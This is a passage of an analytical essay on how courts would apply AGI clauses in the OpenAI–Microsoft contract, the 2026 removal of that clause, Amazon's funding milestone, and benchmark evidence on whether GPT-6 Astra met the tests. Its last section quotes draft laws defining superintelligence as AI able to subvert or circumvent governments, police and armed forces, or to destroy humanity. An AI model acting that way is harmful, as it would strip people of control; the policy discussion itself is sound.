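The FDA decides whether a robot is safe enough to operate on people, so Will did not have to. It would have done so even if J&J and Auris had never signed a contract. The agency has scientists, legal powers to demand data and a formal procedure, and it announces its decision in a dated letter. J&J and the shareholders could argue about why no letter had come, but they could not dispute its absence.

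The contract also named the product, the use and the kind of clearance. It gave the judge a standard for J&J's efforts and a set of records to compare them with. She still had to estimate what would have happened if J&J had kept its promise. That was difficult, but judges make such estimates whenever they award damages for a lost opportunity.

The AGI clause had none of this support. No public agency certifies that a system outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, so a court could not rely on outside certification. An equivalent clause would have named a system, a list of occupations, a test for each occupation and a laboratory that already ran such tests for other customers. Judges could have applied that clause with little trouble, but people who care about AGI might have found it disappointingly narrow.

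Precision also cost the shareholders the $300 million for the first milestone, because the contract named one regulatory route and the FDA moved to another. A clause that defined AGI by a particular test could fail in the same way if researchers abandoned the test or its publisher replaced the questions. A Delaware court would be reluctant to choose a new test for the parties, so the original contract would need to include a procedure for replacing the old one.

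The delay would be harder to fix. Fortis sued in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, and the final judgment came in January 2026. Surgical robots change slowly enough that a judgment this late can still matter to their makers. An AI company would have replaced the disputed model many times in those years, so by the end the two sides would mostly be arguing about money.

### A declaration by the board

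Suppose that in March 2025 OpenAI's board declares a coding agent to be AGI and tells Microsoft that Microsoft's licence does not cover the agent or anything built after it. Microsoft sues within days. It asks the court to rule that the declaration is invalid and to order OpenAI to keep delivering its models until the trial. OpenAI might sue first, to seek a ruling in its favour from a court it prefers.

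Microsoft's request for a temporary order could matter more than the trial. A judge would have to decide within weeks how likely Microsoft was to win and whether money could later compensate it for losing the models. If the judge granted the order, OpenAI would gain little from the declaration for a year or more. If the judge refused, Microsoft's customers might start to leave, and both companies would have a strong reason to settle before anyone ruled on AGI.

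At the trial, Microsoft would argue that the directors had not acted in good faith. The court would read the minutes of their meetings and the test results they had seen. It would want to know whether they had consulted anyone outside the company, and what they and OpenAI's managers had written to each other about Microsoft.

A court would probably uphold the declaration if the directors had spent two months on the question, compared the agent with people in 200 occupations, read a memo from employees who disagreed, and explained why they counted tasks rather than wages. It would probably do so even if many economists thought the directors were wrong, because the directors had used their judgment on a question with no agreed answer.

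In another hypothetical case, the agent and the declaration are the same, but the board met for 40 minutes on the day after Microsoft refused to approve OpenAI's restructuring. One director had written in an email that a declaration would "get us out of the 20 percent". Microsoft would probably win. The same software would then be AGI under the contract in one case but not the other, and neither judge would have decided what AGI is.

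Suppose the directors of a third board doubt that the agent meets the definition but declare AGI anyway, because they sincerely think it is too dangerous for Microsoft to control. Their motive might be better than the other boards', since they are faithful to OpenAI's mission and have nothing to gain. But their legal position might be worse. Under the contract, they had to decide whether the system was AGI, and Microsoft would have a good case because they gave an answer they did not believe.

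Musk worried about the reverse situation, in which OpenAI builds AGI and the board says nothing. It is hard to see who would sue. Microsoft would have little reason to, since it would keep its licence. OpenAI could not sensibly sue over its own board's silence. An outsider such as Musk would first have to show that the contract gave him rights, and his attempt to establish them through the Founding Agreement never produced a ruling.

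A state attorney general might have more success. Local News Matters noted in 2024 that California's attorney general can investigate whether a charity is carrying out its stated purposes, although he had not tried to join Musk's suit. Such an investigation would concern the nonprofit's duty to its mission rather than the licence. It would also have no obvious starting date. The deadline for challenging a declaration can run from the day it is made, but it is hard to identify the day when a board should have made one.

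### A declaration that goes to the panel

Under the October 2025 terms, a court would have looked at the panel's work more than the board's. Suppose three experts verify a declaration of AGI by two votes to one, and Microsoft loses its exclusive rights. Microsoft would need grounds for setting the decision aside, and disagreement from better-known scientists would not be enough. One of the experts might have owned shares in OpenAI, or OpenAI might have hidden the results of tests that the system failed. The panel might also have answered the wrong question, for example by deciding that the system was as good as humans when the contract required it to be better.

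Microsoft's best argument would probably be about what the definition means, and its chances would depend on which procedure the companies had agreed to. In the invented economy of clerks, translators, electricians and lawyers, the system outperformed humans at 60 percent of tasks, but those tasks earned only 33 percent of wages. Suppose the panel finds these figures and verifies AGI because 60 percent is more than half. If the panel is making an expert determination, Microsoft can accept every figure and ask a court to rule that "most economically valuable work" is measured by wages. If the court agrees, the system is not AGI. If the panel is an arbitration tribunal, its decision to count tasks instead of wages would normally stand, even if a judge thought it was wrong.

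The words "independent expert panel" in the announcement suggest expert determination, but a court would look at the full agreement to see whether the experts could decide legal questions, whether both companies had a right to be heard, and whether the decision was final. The companies published none of these terms.

If the panel rejected OpenAI's declaration, OpenAI would be the one to sue, and it would face the same obstacles. It might do better with a complaint about the process, for example that Microsoft had rejected every candidate for the third seat or kept asking for new tests for months. The Federal Arbitration Act allows a court to appoint an arbitrator when the agreed method fails, but not an expert, so OpenAI would have to rely on the contract and general law.

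That law would help OpenAI if it could prove deliberate obstruction, because courts are unwilling to let a company benefit from blocking a step that the contract requires. It would help much less if the companies had forgotten to set a deadline or plan for a deadlock. Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court's Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, take the robot case as a sign that the implied covenant can add little to what parties have written. A judge who followed that decision might conclude that OpenAI should have negotiated a better clause.

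In either lawsuit, the judge would examine how the companies appointed the experts, what question the contract required them to answer, what OpenAI let them see, and how they explained their answer. The court might never examine the model itself.

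## The removal of the clause in 2026

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, up to $50 billion of it from Amazon, Microsoft's rival in cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement the same day that the October 2025 terms still applied, including the unpublished definition of AGI and the process for applying it. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and its share of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue earned through other cloud companies.

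On television that morning, Altman sounded less attached to the arrangement. The interviewer in CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026) asked him whether any of the new deals had limits tied to AGI. Altman said that the Microsoft contract had one, but that OpenAI now thought of AGI as a "near term thing" and was not making new deals that stop when it arrives.

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI and Microsoft announced an amended agreement. The announcement does not mention AGI or a panel.

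### The old and new terms

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API only on Azure until the panel verifies AGI, with few exceptions | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | About 20 percent of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | Same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
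| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20 percent of its Azure sales of OpenAI models | None |
| Microsoft's access to research IP | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Compute thresholds for Microsoft's own models | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

The 2030 date for the payments may not have been new. The October announcement gave no end date for them, but the next day Nadella told investors that the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights would continue "until AGI or through 2030" (Microsoft, *Earnings Call Transcript*). If he meant whichever came first, the payments were already due to end by 2030, and the amendment changed what could end them earlier from AGI to the cap.

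*Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) contrasts the new end date with payments "continuing in perpetuity". Nadella's version is probably more reliable because he knew the contract, although he condensed it into one sentence.

The new terms still leave room for interpretation. OpenAI must release its products first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support them. Read literally, the exception requires both conditions, so OpenAI might have to wait if Microsoft could not support a product but had not chosen to turn it down. A dispute over this would affect the launch of one product rather than the whole partnership.

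### How reporters concluded that the clause was gone

Reporters inferred the end of the AGI clause from one phrase in the announcement, which says OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) calls this "an apparent reference" to the clause. Willison drew the same conclusion but added "as far as I can tell". Field argued that technology progress includes AGI "under any reasonable logic". Field also wrote that the companies had "officially" dropped the clause, which goes further than the announcement.

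The inference is very strong for the payments, because OpenAI could hardly reach AGI without technological progress. It is also strong for Microsoft's exclusive rights, because the new licence is non-exclusive whether or not AGI arrives.

The evidence that the clause was removed is weaker for research IP and the compute thresholds. Both depended on AGI under the October terms, and the April announcement mentions neither. An amendment normally leaves in place whatever it does not change, so a definition of AGI might survive in the contract for those two purposes. But a person familiar with Microsoft's position expressed relief to The Irish Times, which suggests the companies removed the whole clause, or at least everything in it that Microsoft cared about.

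Nadella discussed the amendment with investors on 29 April. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings*, he said that Microsoft had a leading AI model "royalty-free", with rights until 2032, and that "we fully plan to exploit it". This fits the view that AGI no longer matters to the licence, but he could already give the 2032 date in October, when the clause still existed.

Microsoft's report for the quarter to March 2026 covers a period that ended before the amendment. Its notes on investments, leases and legal contingencies mention neither the amendment nor AGI. A prospectus for OpenAI's first public sale of shares would be a better place to look for its text, because US rules generally require a company to file its most important contracts at that point. OpenAI could still ask to keep some passages confidential.

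### What each company gave up

Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence and Azure's exclusive right to offer the API. If Nadella's October summary was right, those rights could have lasted until the end of 2030, more than four and a half years after the amendment. In return, Microsoft could stop sharing revenue from Azure sales of OpenAI's models with OpenAI, which saves it $20 million on every $100 million of sales. A finding of AGI could also no longer end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

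OpenAI gained the freedom to sell anywhere, but it could no longer end its payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI. Suppose OpenAI earns $50 billion a year and pays Microsoft $10 billion of that. Under the old terms, if a panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027, OpenAI would have saved $30 billion over the next three years. Under the new terms, it keeps paying until the end of 2030 or until it reaches the cap.

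The companies did not publish the cap, so outsiders cannot tell which of them got the better deal. If OpenAI in this example had $15 billion left to pay under the cap at the end of 2027, it would finish in 18 months, and the amendment would cost it half as much as it would without a cap. If it had $40 billion left, the cap would make no difference before 2030.

With a cap, better technology can also still shorten the payments. If a new model doubled OpenAI's revenue to $100 billion a year, OpenAI would pay Microsoft $20 billion a year and clear the remaining $15 billion in nine months. The payments would end early without anyone having to decide whether the model was AGI.

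Like the profit test of 2023, the new terms let a sum of money end one of Microsoft's rights. But the cap requires only a record of what OpenAI has paid, while the 2023 test required a forecast of what a system could earn. The two sides may still disagree about what counts as revenue, but auditors routinely settle such questions.

### Why the companies removed it

In Microsoft's copy of the announcement, the companies say that the amendment simplifies their partnership and that "greater predictability" will help them both build AI systems on a large scale. The announcement gives no reason for dropping AGI in particular, and more specific explanations come from reporters and analysts.

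The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon. The Decoder, summarising The Information, reports that this plan led directly to the renegotiation because Microsoft thought it might violate the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves over several weeks. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that Microsoft had hinted at disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action. She thinks the amendment was largely Microsoft's approval of what OpenAI was already doing.

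The disagreement was probably about the definition of "stateless", not the definition of AGI. The February statement said that Azure was still the only cloud for stateless API calls. GeekWire explains that in a stateless call, a program sends a model a question, gets an answer and ends the connection. Amazon and OpenAI were building a "stateful" service, in which an AI agent remembers earlier work and can act across several systems. But a developer can build such an agent by storing its memory separately and making a new stateless call whenever it needs an answer. A product that looked stateful to customers could therefore run on calls that an engineer would consider stateless, and the companies had promised that Azure would host any stateless calls that came out of the Amazon partnership.

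This explains the timing of the amendment and why Azure lost its exclusive right to the API, and it partly explains why AGI disappeared from the terms. Once Microsoft had agreed to give up its exclusive licence as well, a finding of AGI could affect only the payments and the research IP. A date and a sum of money could settle both, so it made little sense to keep a panel of experts.

Field connects the amendment to OpenAI's reported plans for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Altman told CNBC in February that OpenAI was open to going public at the right time. Potential investors would want to know whether OpenAI will still be paying Microsoft a fifth of its revenue in 2029. That used to depend on whether OpenAI declared AGI and a panel agreed, but it now depends on a date and a cap, which are easy to explain. An IPO is a plausible motive for the amendment,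 but the announcement does not mention one.

Microsoft's wish for secure access to the technology better explains the October agreement, which already covered models built after AGI, than the April terms. By April, Microsoft may have been more concerned about depending too heavily on OpenAI. It had invested $5 billion in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, said it was reducing its exposure to OpenAI. His colleague Wes Miller thought the new terms would also ease regulators' worries about customers being locked in to Microsoft.

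Microsoft still depended on OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or roughly $281 billion. OpenAI can pay for those orders only if it sells enough, so Microsoft had some reason to let it sell through other companies.

The last explanation is that the companies doubted whether anyone could apply the trigger. The Decoder reported that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. He and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would define what that meant when the time came, which would be a poor basis for a contract.

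On CNBC, however, Altman said the reason to avoid such terms in new deals was that AGI seemed close. Even a clear definition would not solve that problem, because few partners would spend billions on a deal that might end in two years. A vague definition makes it worse, since the partner cannot tell whether it has two years or six. Fixed dates removed both the risk of an early end and the vagueness, whereas a new definition of AGI could have removed only the vagueness.

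### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have created a second private AGI trigger two months before Microsoft and OpenAI removed theirs. On 25 February, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an IPO. The companies were still negotiating the terms.

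The contract they signed two days later confirms most of this report, but not the part about AGI. In *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter it filed with the SEC, Amazon promises to buy the remaining $35 billion of shares if OpenAI lists on a US stock exchange. Amazon must also buy them within five business days of being told that a "Mandatory Funding Event" has happened, but it blacked out the definition of that event.

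Amazon's next quarterly report refers to OpenAI "meeting specified milestones", as quoted in *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) by Calcbench, a financial data company. Calcbench adds that, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI must achieve AGI. GeekWire treats this as speculation and thinks Altman's comment on CNBC suggests otherwise.

The reported AGI condition is plausible but unconfirmed. Altman said that OpenAI was not making new deals that stop at AGI, but that does not rule out a term that would make Amazon start paying at AGI. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned only "certain milestones" in the same interview. The Information was right about both sums and about the public listing, which makes its account of AGI more credible. But the companies could have changed the milestone in the final two days of negotiation, or combined AGI with something more ordinary,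 such as a revenue target.

If the milestone is AGI, OpenAI stands to gain $35 billion by reaching it. The letter requires OpenAI to notify Amazon within two business days of the event. The published text does not specify who decides whether the event has happened, although the blacked-out definition might. A judge in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which heard the surgical robot case, would decide any lawsuit without a jury.

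A dispute is most likely if OpenAI's value falls. Amazon can buy the shares at any time before a listing, at a fixed price of about $688 each. If they are worth $1,000, it has good reason to buy them without waiting for a milestone. If they are worth $400, Amazon would rather wait, and OpenAI would have a strong reason to claim that it had reached the milestone. A judge might then doubt that OpenAI had built AGI, because investors valued it so poorly.

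Amazon bought the first $15 billion of OpenAI shares in early 2026, and its quarterly report of 30 April still described the other $35 billion as a commitment. That commitment expires on 31 December 2028, or earlier if the two companies end their agreement to develop products together. If OpenAI goes public first and meets the remaining conditions, Amazon will owe the money without anyone having to decide whether OpenAI has reached the secret milestone.

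## Whether the systems of late 2026 would have met the tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 129 days after the amendment that ended the AGI clause. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He closed the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era."

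Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to the newsletter Tech Trenches (2026). He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI has become a marketing term. At OpenAI's autumn 2026 revenue, a verified declaration under the October 2025 terms would have saved the company about $2 billion a quarter in payments to Microsoft.

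Applying the old tests to Astra is therefore hypothetical, because the contract no longer binds anyone. "Astra" alone here means the September model, which was the subject of the public argument about AGI. OpenAI has since launched a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates that launch to 17 November.

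### What studies of paid work found

*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) compared OpenAI's claim with the charter's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The most direct test would be to give AI systems and people the same paid work and compare the results.

OpenAI built a test of this kind, GDPval, in 2025. It consists of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks and produced the human answers. Other professionals from the same occupation compared each human answer with an AI's, without knowing which was which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 model had beaten or tied the professional in about 71 percent of comparisons. That figure includes ties, in which the model did not outperform the professional.

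OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra at its launch. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called this an odd omission, since GDPval is OpenAI's own measure of the kind of work its definition of AGI refers to.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran Astra on its own adaptation of the GDPval tasks. Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means the older model would be expected to win about 56 percent of comparisons between the two. Astra may have stopped work too early, since it used 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol used 45. But the gap between the two models does not show whether either is better than a professional.

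The newest result has the same problem, because it compares a model with an earlier model rather than with people. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than Astra on GDPval v2, an internal OpenAI test with longer projects in consulting, finance and design.

AI systems look much less capable on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes it as a measure of real remote work, which research benchmarks capture poorly because they often test isolated skills. According to The Decoder, the index contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the work of a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's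 work to be at least as good.

When the index appeared in 2025, the best automation rate was 2.5 percent, or 6 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported a best rate of 15.8 percent, or about 38 projects, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. The Decoder gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1 percent.

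That update did not include Astra, which would probably do better than Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and Fable 5 scored 17.4 percent. But even if Astra's automation rate were double Fable 5's, its work would still be worse than the professional's in about two projects out of three.

### Why the results differ

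Both studies can be right, partly because they use different units of work. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and produces something like a report or a spreadsheet. A project in the Remote Labor Index is a whole commission, such as an animated video or a set of architectural drawings, and one bad mistake can make the result unusable.

A system might match a professional 80 percent of the time on each of a project's eight parts. If the parts are independent and all of them have to be good enough, the system will match the professional on about 17 percent of whole projects. A researcher who tested the parts separately would report 80 percent for the same system.

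The results also depend on which work is sampled, and neither GDPval nor a sample of freelance work represents the whole economy. GDPval draws on salaried office professions, where the product is often text. Freelancers sell more design, video and other visual work, which has been harder for AI systems.

The studies also address different words in the charter's definition. GDPval is better evidence for "outperforms humans", because its graders can prefer the AI's version, whereas the Remote Labor Index's automation rate counts equal and better work together. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence for "highly autonomous", because the AI has to turn a client's brief into a finished product. It also gives a price for each project, which helps show whether the work is "economically valuable".

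Neither study settles "most", which still depends on whether one counts tasks, hours or wages, and on whether physical work is included.

Autonomy also depends on reliability. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions in a data analysis test correctly on all five attempts. That is useful to an analyst who checks the answers, but an employer who wanted to leave the system unsupervised would need to know which of the other questions it got wrong.

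OpenAI reported a score of 41.4 percent for Astra on AutomationBench, while Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the test and reported 69 percent. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was 23 points in OpenAI's results and 9 points in Artificial Analysis's. A panel would have had to find out why the results differed before relying on either set.

Astra probably did not meet the charter's definition if all paid work counts. The case is closer if only computer work counts, since the GDPval results suggest that AI can already match professionals on many well-specified tasks. But the definition also requires a high degree of autonomy, and the best published success rate on whole projects is still far below half.

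### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's announcement relied more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, with a score of 99.9 percent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that score and reports a second, 62.7 percent. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used two features of OpenAI's service, one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and one that condenses a long history so the model can keep using it.

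OpenAI had been arguing for such features since the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in the official harness, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed this partly to the loss of the model's reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the technology around it. ARC Prize replied that one standardized approach kept comparisons between companies fair.

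Both arguments are reasonable, but OpenAI's launch table mixed the two approaches by putting Astra's 99.9 percent next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same mistake. It points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7 percent against 7.8 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

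Using the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This baseline is fairly demanding because it excludes everyone who failed.

ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. Mike Knoop, one of ARC Prize's founders, added that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

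ARC Prize also defines AGI differently from the charter, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could learn new games quickly and still be bad at running a payroll, or do most existing jobs well after years of specialised training but learn new ones slowly. The benchmark is therefore only indirect evidence of whether a system meets the charter's definition, although a system that adapts to unfamiliar situations is likely to need less supervision at work.

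Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus called the announcement an attempted "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Marcus wrote that the Astra model looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested a genuine advance, in a post that gleem quoted on a discussion forum in *On Progress Toward AGI*. The research firm Forrester criticises Marcus, noting that he helped to develop a definition of AGI but later used a list of ten requirements from a bet, some of which it thinks are closer to superintelligence.

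His complaint about corporate fiat is scientifically strong, but it would have mattered little under the 2019 agreement, which left the decision to OpenAI's board.

### The set-up a panel would have had to choose

If the October 2025 terms had still been in force, OpenAI had declared Astra to be AGI, and the experts had decided to use ARC-AGI-3 as evidence, Microsoft would have wanted them to use the Standard harness and OpenAI the Provider Adapter.

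Microsoft could have argued that a generally intelligent system should be able to decide for itself what to remember. ARC Prize similarly believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. Using the same software for everyone also prevents a developer from designing its own test.

OpenAI could have answered that the 2019 contract defined AGI as a "system", not a model. Customers who use Astra through OpenAI's service can also use the memory features, so testing the model without them would leave out part of the system available to customers. For a contract about commercial products, this seems the better argument. OpenAI also says it did not build the features for these games.

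But it is hard to decide which tools count as part of the system. TechRepublic reports that Nvidia scored 100 percent on the same benchmark by adding memory and other tools to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scores about 30 percent by itself. If such tools count, a customer might turn a model that is not AGI into a system that is, without the developer's involvement. The panel would have needed a rule about which tools were allowed and who had to supply them.

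It would also have had to choose how much computing Astra could use for each answer. In the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5 percent to 62.7 percent depending on this setting, while with the Provider Adapter it never fell below 96.7 percent. The Provider Adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness's best run.

Comparing Astra with humans would have raised another problem, because the result depends on which human score is used. ARC Prize says humans can solve all of the games, but TechRepublic reports that the average human tester scored 48 percent. Both can be true if different people solve different games. If that score is comparable with Astra's, Astra beat the average tester with either harness, but it came close to the best human result for each game only with the Provider Adapter.

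The experts could have asked for both sets of results, which ARC Prize now plans to publish. They would have had better evidence, but would still have had to decide which result mattered under the contract.

### OpenAI's finances against $100 billion

The 2023 test reportedly required a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit. OpenAI's finances offer some evidence, but none of it comes from published audited accounts. CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* that the company had filed confidentially for a public offering.

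| Measure | Latest figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | Unaudited, from press reports of an investor presentation |
| Annualized revenue | About $40 billion | Unaudited, third quarter multiplied by four |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | Unaudited, from a press report |
| Spending above revenue, 2025 | About $21 billion | Press report, no published accounts |
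| Profit that Astra could generate | Unknown | No published forecast |

The quarterly figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which summarizes reports by The Information and the Wall Street Journal. Annualized revenue projects a recent period over a full year, which can be very misleading for a fast-growing company. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites the Financial Times in putting OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13 billion. The figure of more than $20 billion often given for that year was an annualized rate. Twenty percent of the actual revenue would be about $2.6 billion, not the $4 billion implied by the higher figure.

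None of this revenue is profit. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, and it made operating losses of $10.1 billion and $10.9 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026. Together with the 2025 shortfall, these losses total about $42 billion. If the test had required OpenAI to recover its losses and then earn $100 billion, it would have needed at least $142 billion in future profit.

An operating loss is also different from cash burn, which is how much more cash leaves a company than its business brings in. A company may pay for computer chips immediately but spread their cost over several years in its accounts, while shares given to employees count as an expense but use no cash. OpenAI could therefore have burned more or less cash that quarter than the $10.9 billion it lost.

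Anthropic's accounts show how much the measure of profit matters. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 but an operating loss of only $693 million, according to Khaama Press' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Most of the difference came from an increase in the estimated value of notes that investors can convert into shares, not from money spent on running the business.

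The 2023 test depended on what a system could earn, so past losses would not have disqualified Astra. OpenAI's revenue had just grown by about 50 percent in one quarter. Four more quarters of that growth would bring revenue to about $51 billion a quarter, but one more quarter followed by no growth would leave it at $15 billion, less than the roughly $21 billion OpenAI was already spending each quarter. Two forecasters could therefore use the same record and disagree about whether there would be any profit.

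They would also have had to decide how long Astra would be on sale. OpenAI introduced a successor after 11 weeks and cut the price of input and output by 20 percent. No single model could earn $100 billion in 11 weeks at a rate near the company's current revenue. OpenAI would have had to argue that "system" covered Astra and its successors, or that the forecast should assume customers would keep using the original model for years.

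The answer would therefore have depended on the forecasting method that Microsoft approved.

### The case for and against each test

The board's good-faith decision has its own row in the table, since it could have been valid even if it was wrong.

| Test | Best case for "met" | Best case for "not met" | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter's definition, all paid work | Astra can operate ordinary software and does well on tests in many fields | No study shows it outperforming people at physical work, and AI fails most whole freelance projects | Comparisons with people across the economy, weighted by an agreed measure |
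| Charter's definition, computer work only | An earlier model already matched or beat professionals on most GDPval tasks | The best published automation rate is about 16 percent, and ties are not wins | Astra's results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, with wins and ties counted separately |
| Board's good-faith decision, 2019 | OpenAI's president says he believes AGI is here, and directors could defend a favourable way of counting work | Directors who relied on game scores would have ignored the work in the definition | Minutes, the test results the directors saw, and their messages about Microsoft |
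| Ability to generate about $100 billion, 2023 | Revenue grew by about 50 percent in one quarter (unaudited) | OpenAI spends about $2 for every $1 it takes in (unaudited), and models are soon replaced | A forecast using the method Microsoft approved, with a stated period and list of costs |
| Profit of $100 billion already earned, a common misreading of the 2023 test | None | OpenAI is still making large operating losses (unaudited) | Audited accounts |
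| Expert panel, October 2025 | 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features | 62.7 percent in the Standard harness, and ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI | The unpublished definition, followed by the panel's own tests of the system |

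## What carries over to a law against superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, the same day OpenAI released Astra and Brockman said he believed the company had reached AGI. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) noted the coincidence. A formal claim to have built AGI could have saved OpenAI billions of dollars under its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, but prosecutors could quote such a claim under a ban.

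### Four definitions of superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 open letter, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The accompanying text describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

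This definition resembles the charter's definition of AGI but is much harder to meet, because a system must beat all humans by a significant margin and "essentially all" replaces "most". It drops the economic language, so an assessor would not have to choose between counting hours and counting wages, and the word "cognitive" excludes most of what electricians do. The assessor would still have to decide how many exceptions "essentially all" allows.

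*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a draft treaty that defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. It would be AI whose mental abilities are so far above the human level that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The institute is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction.

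No laboratory can complete that test. Under the treaty, the parties therefore presume that a developer who breaks the limits on training without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. The definition explains the treaty's purpose, but the treaty restricts developers mainly through the limits on training.

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted for the UK, covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not mention intelligence, so a system that surpassed every scientist would probably not qualify if it could not resist being switched off. A program that spread through police computers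 and adapted to every attempt to remove it might qualify, even if it could not do simple tasks such as writing a letter.

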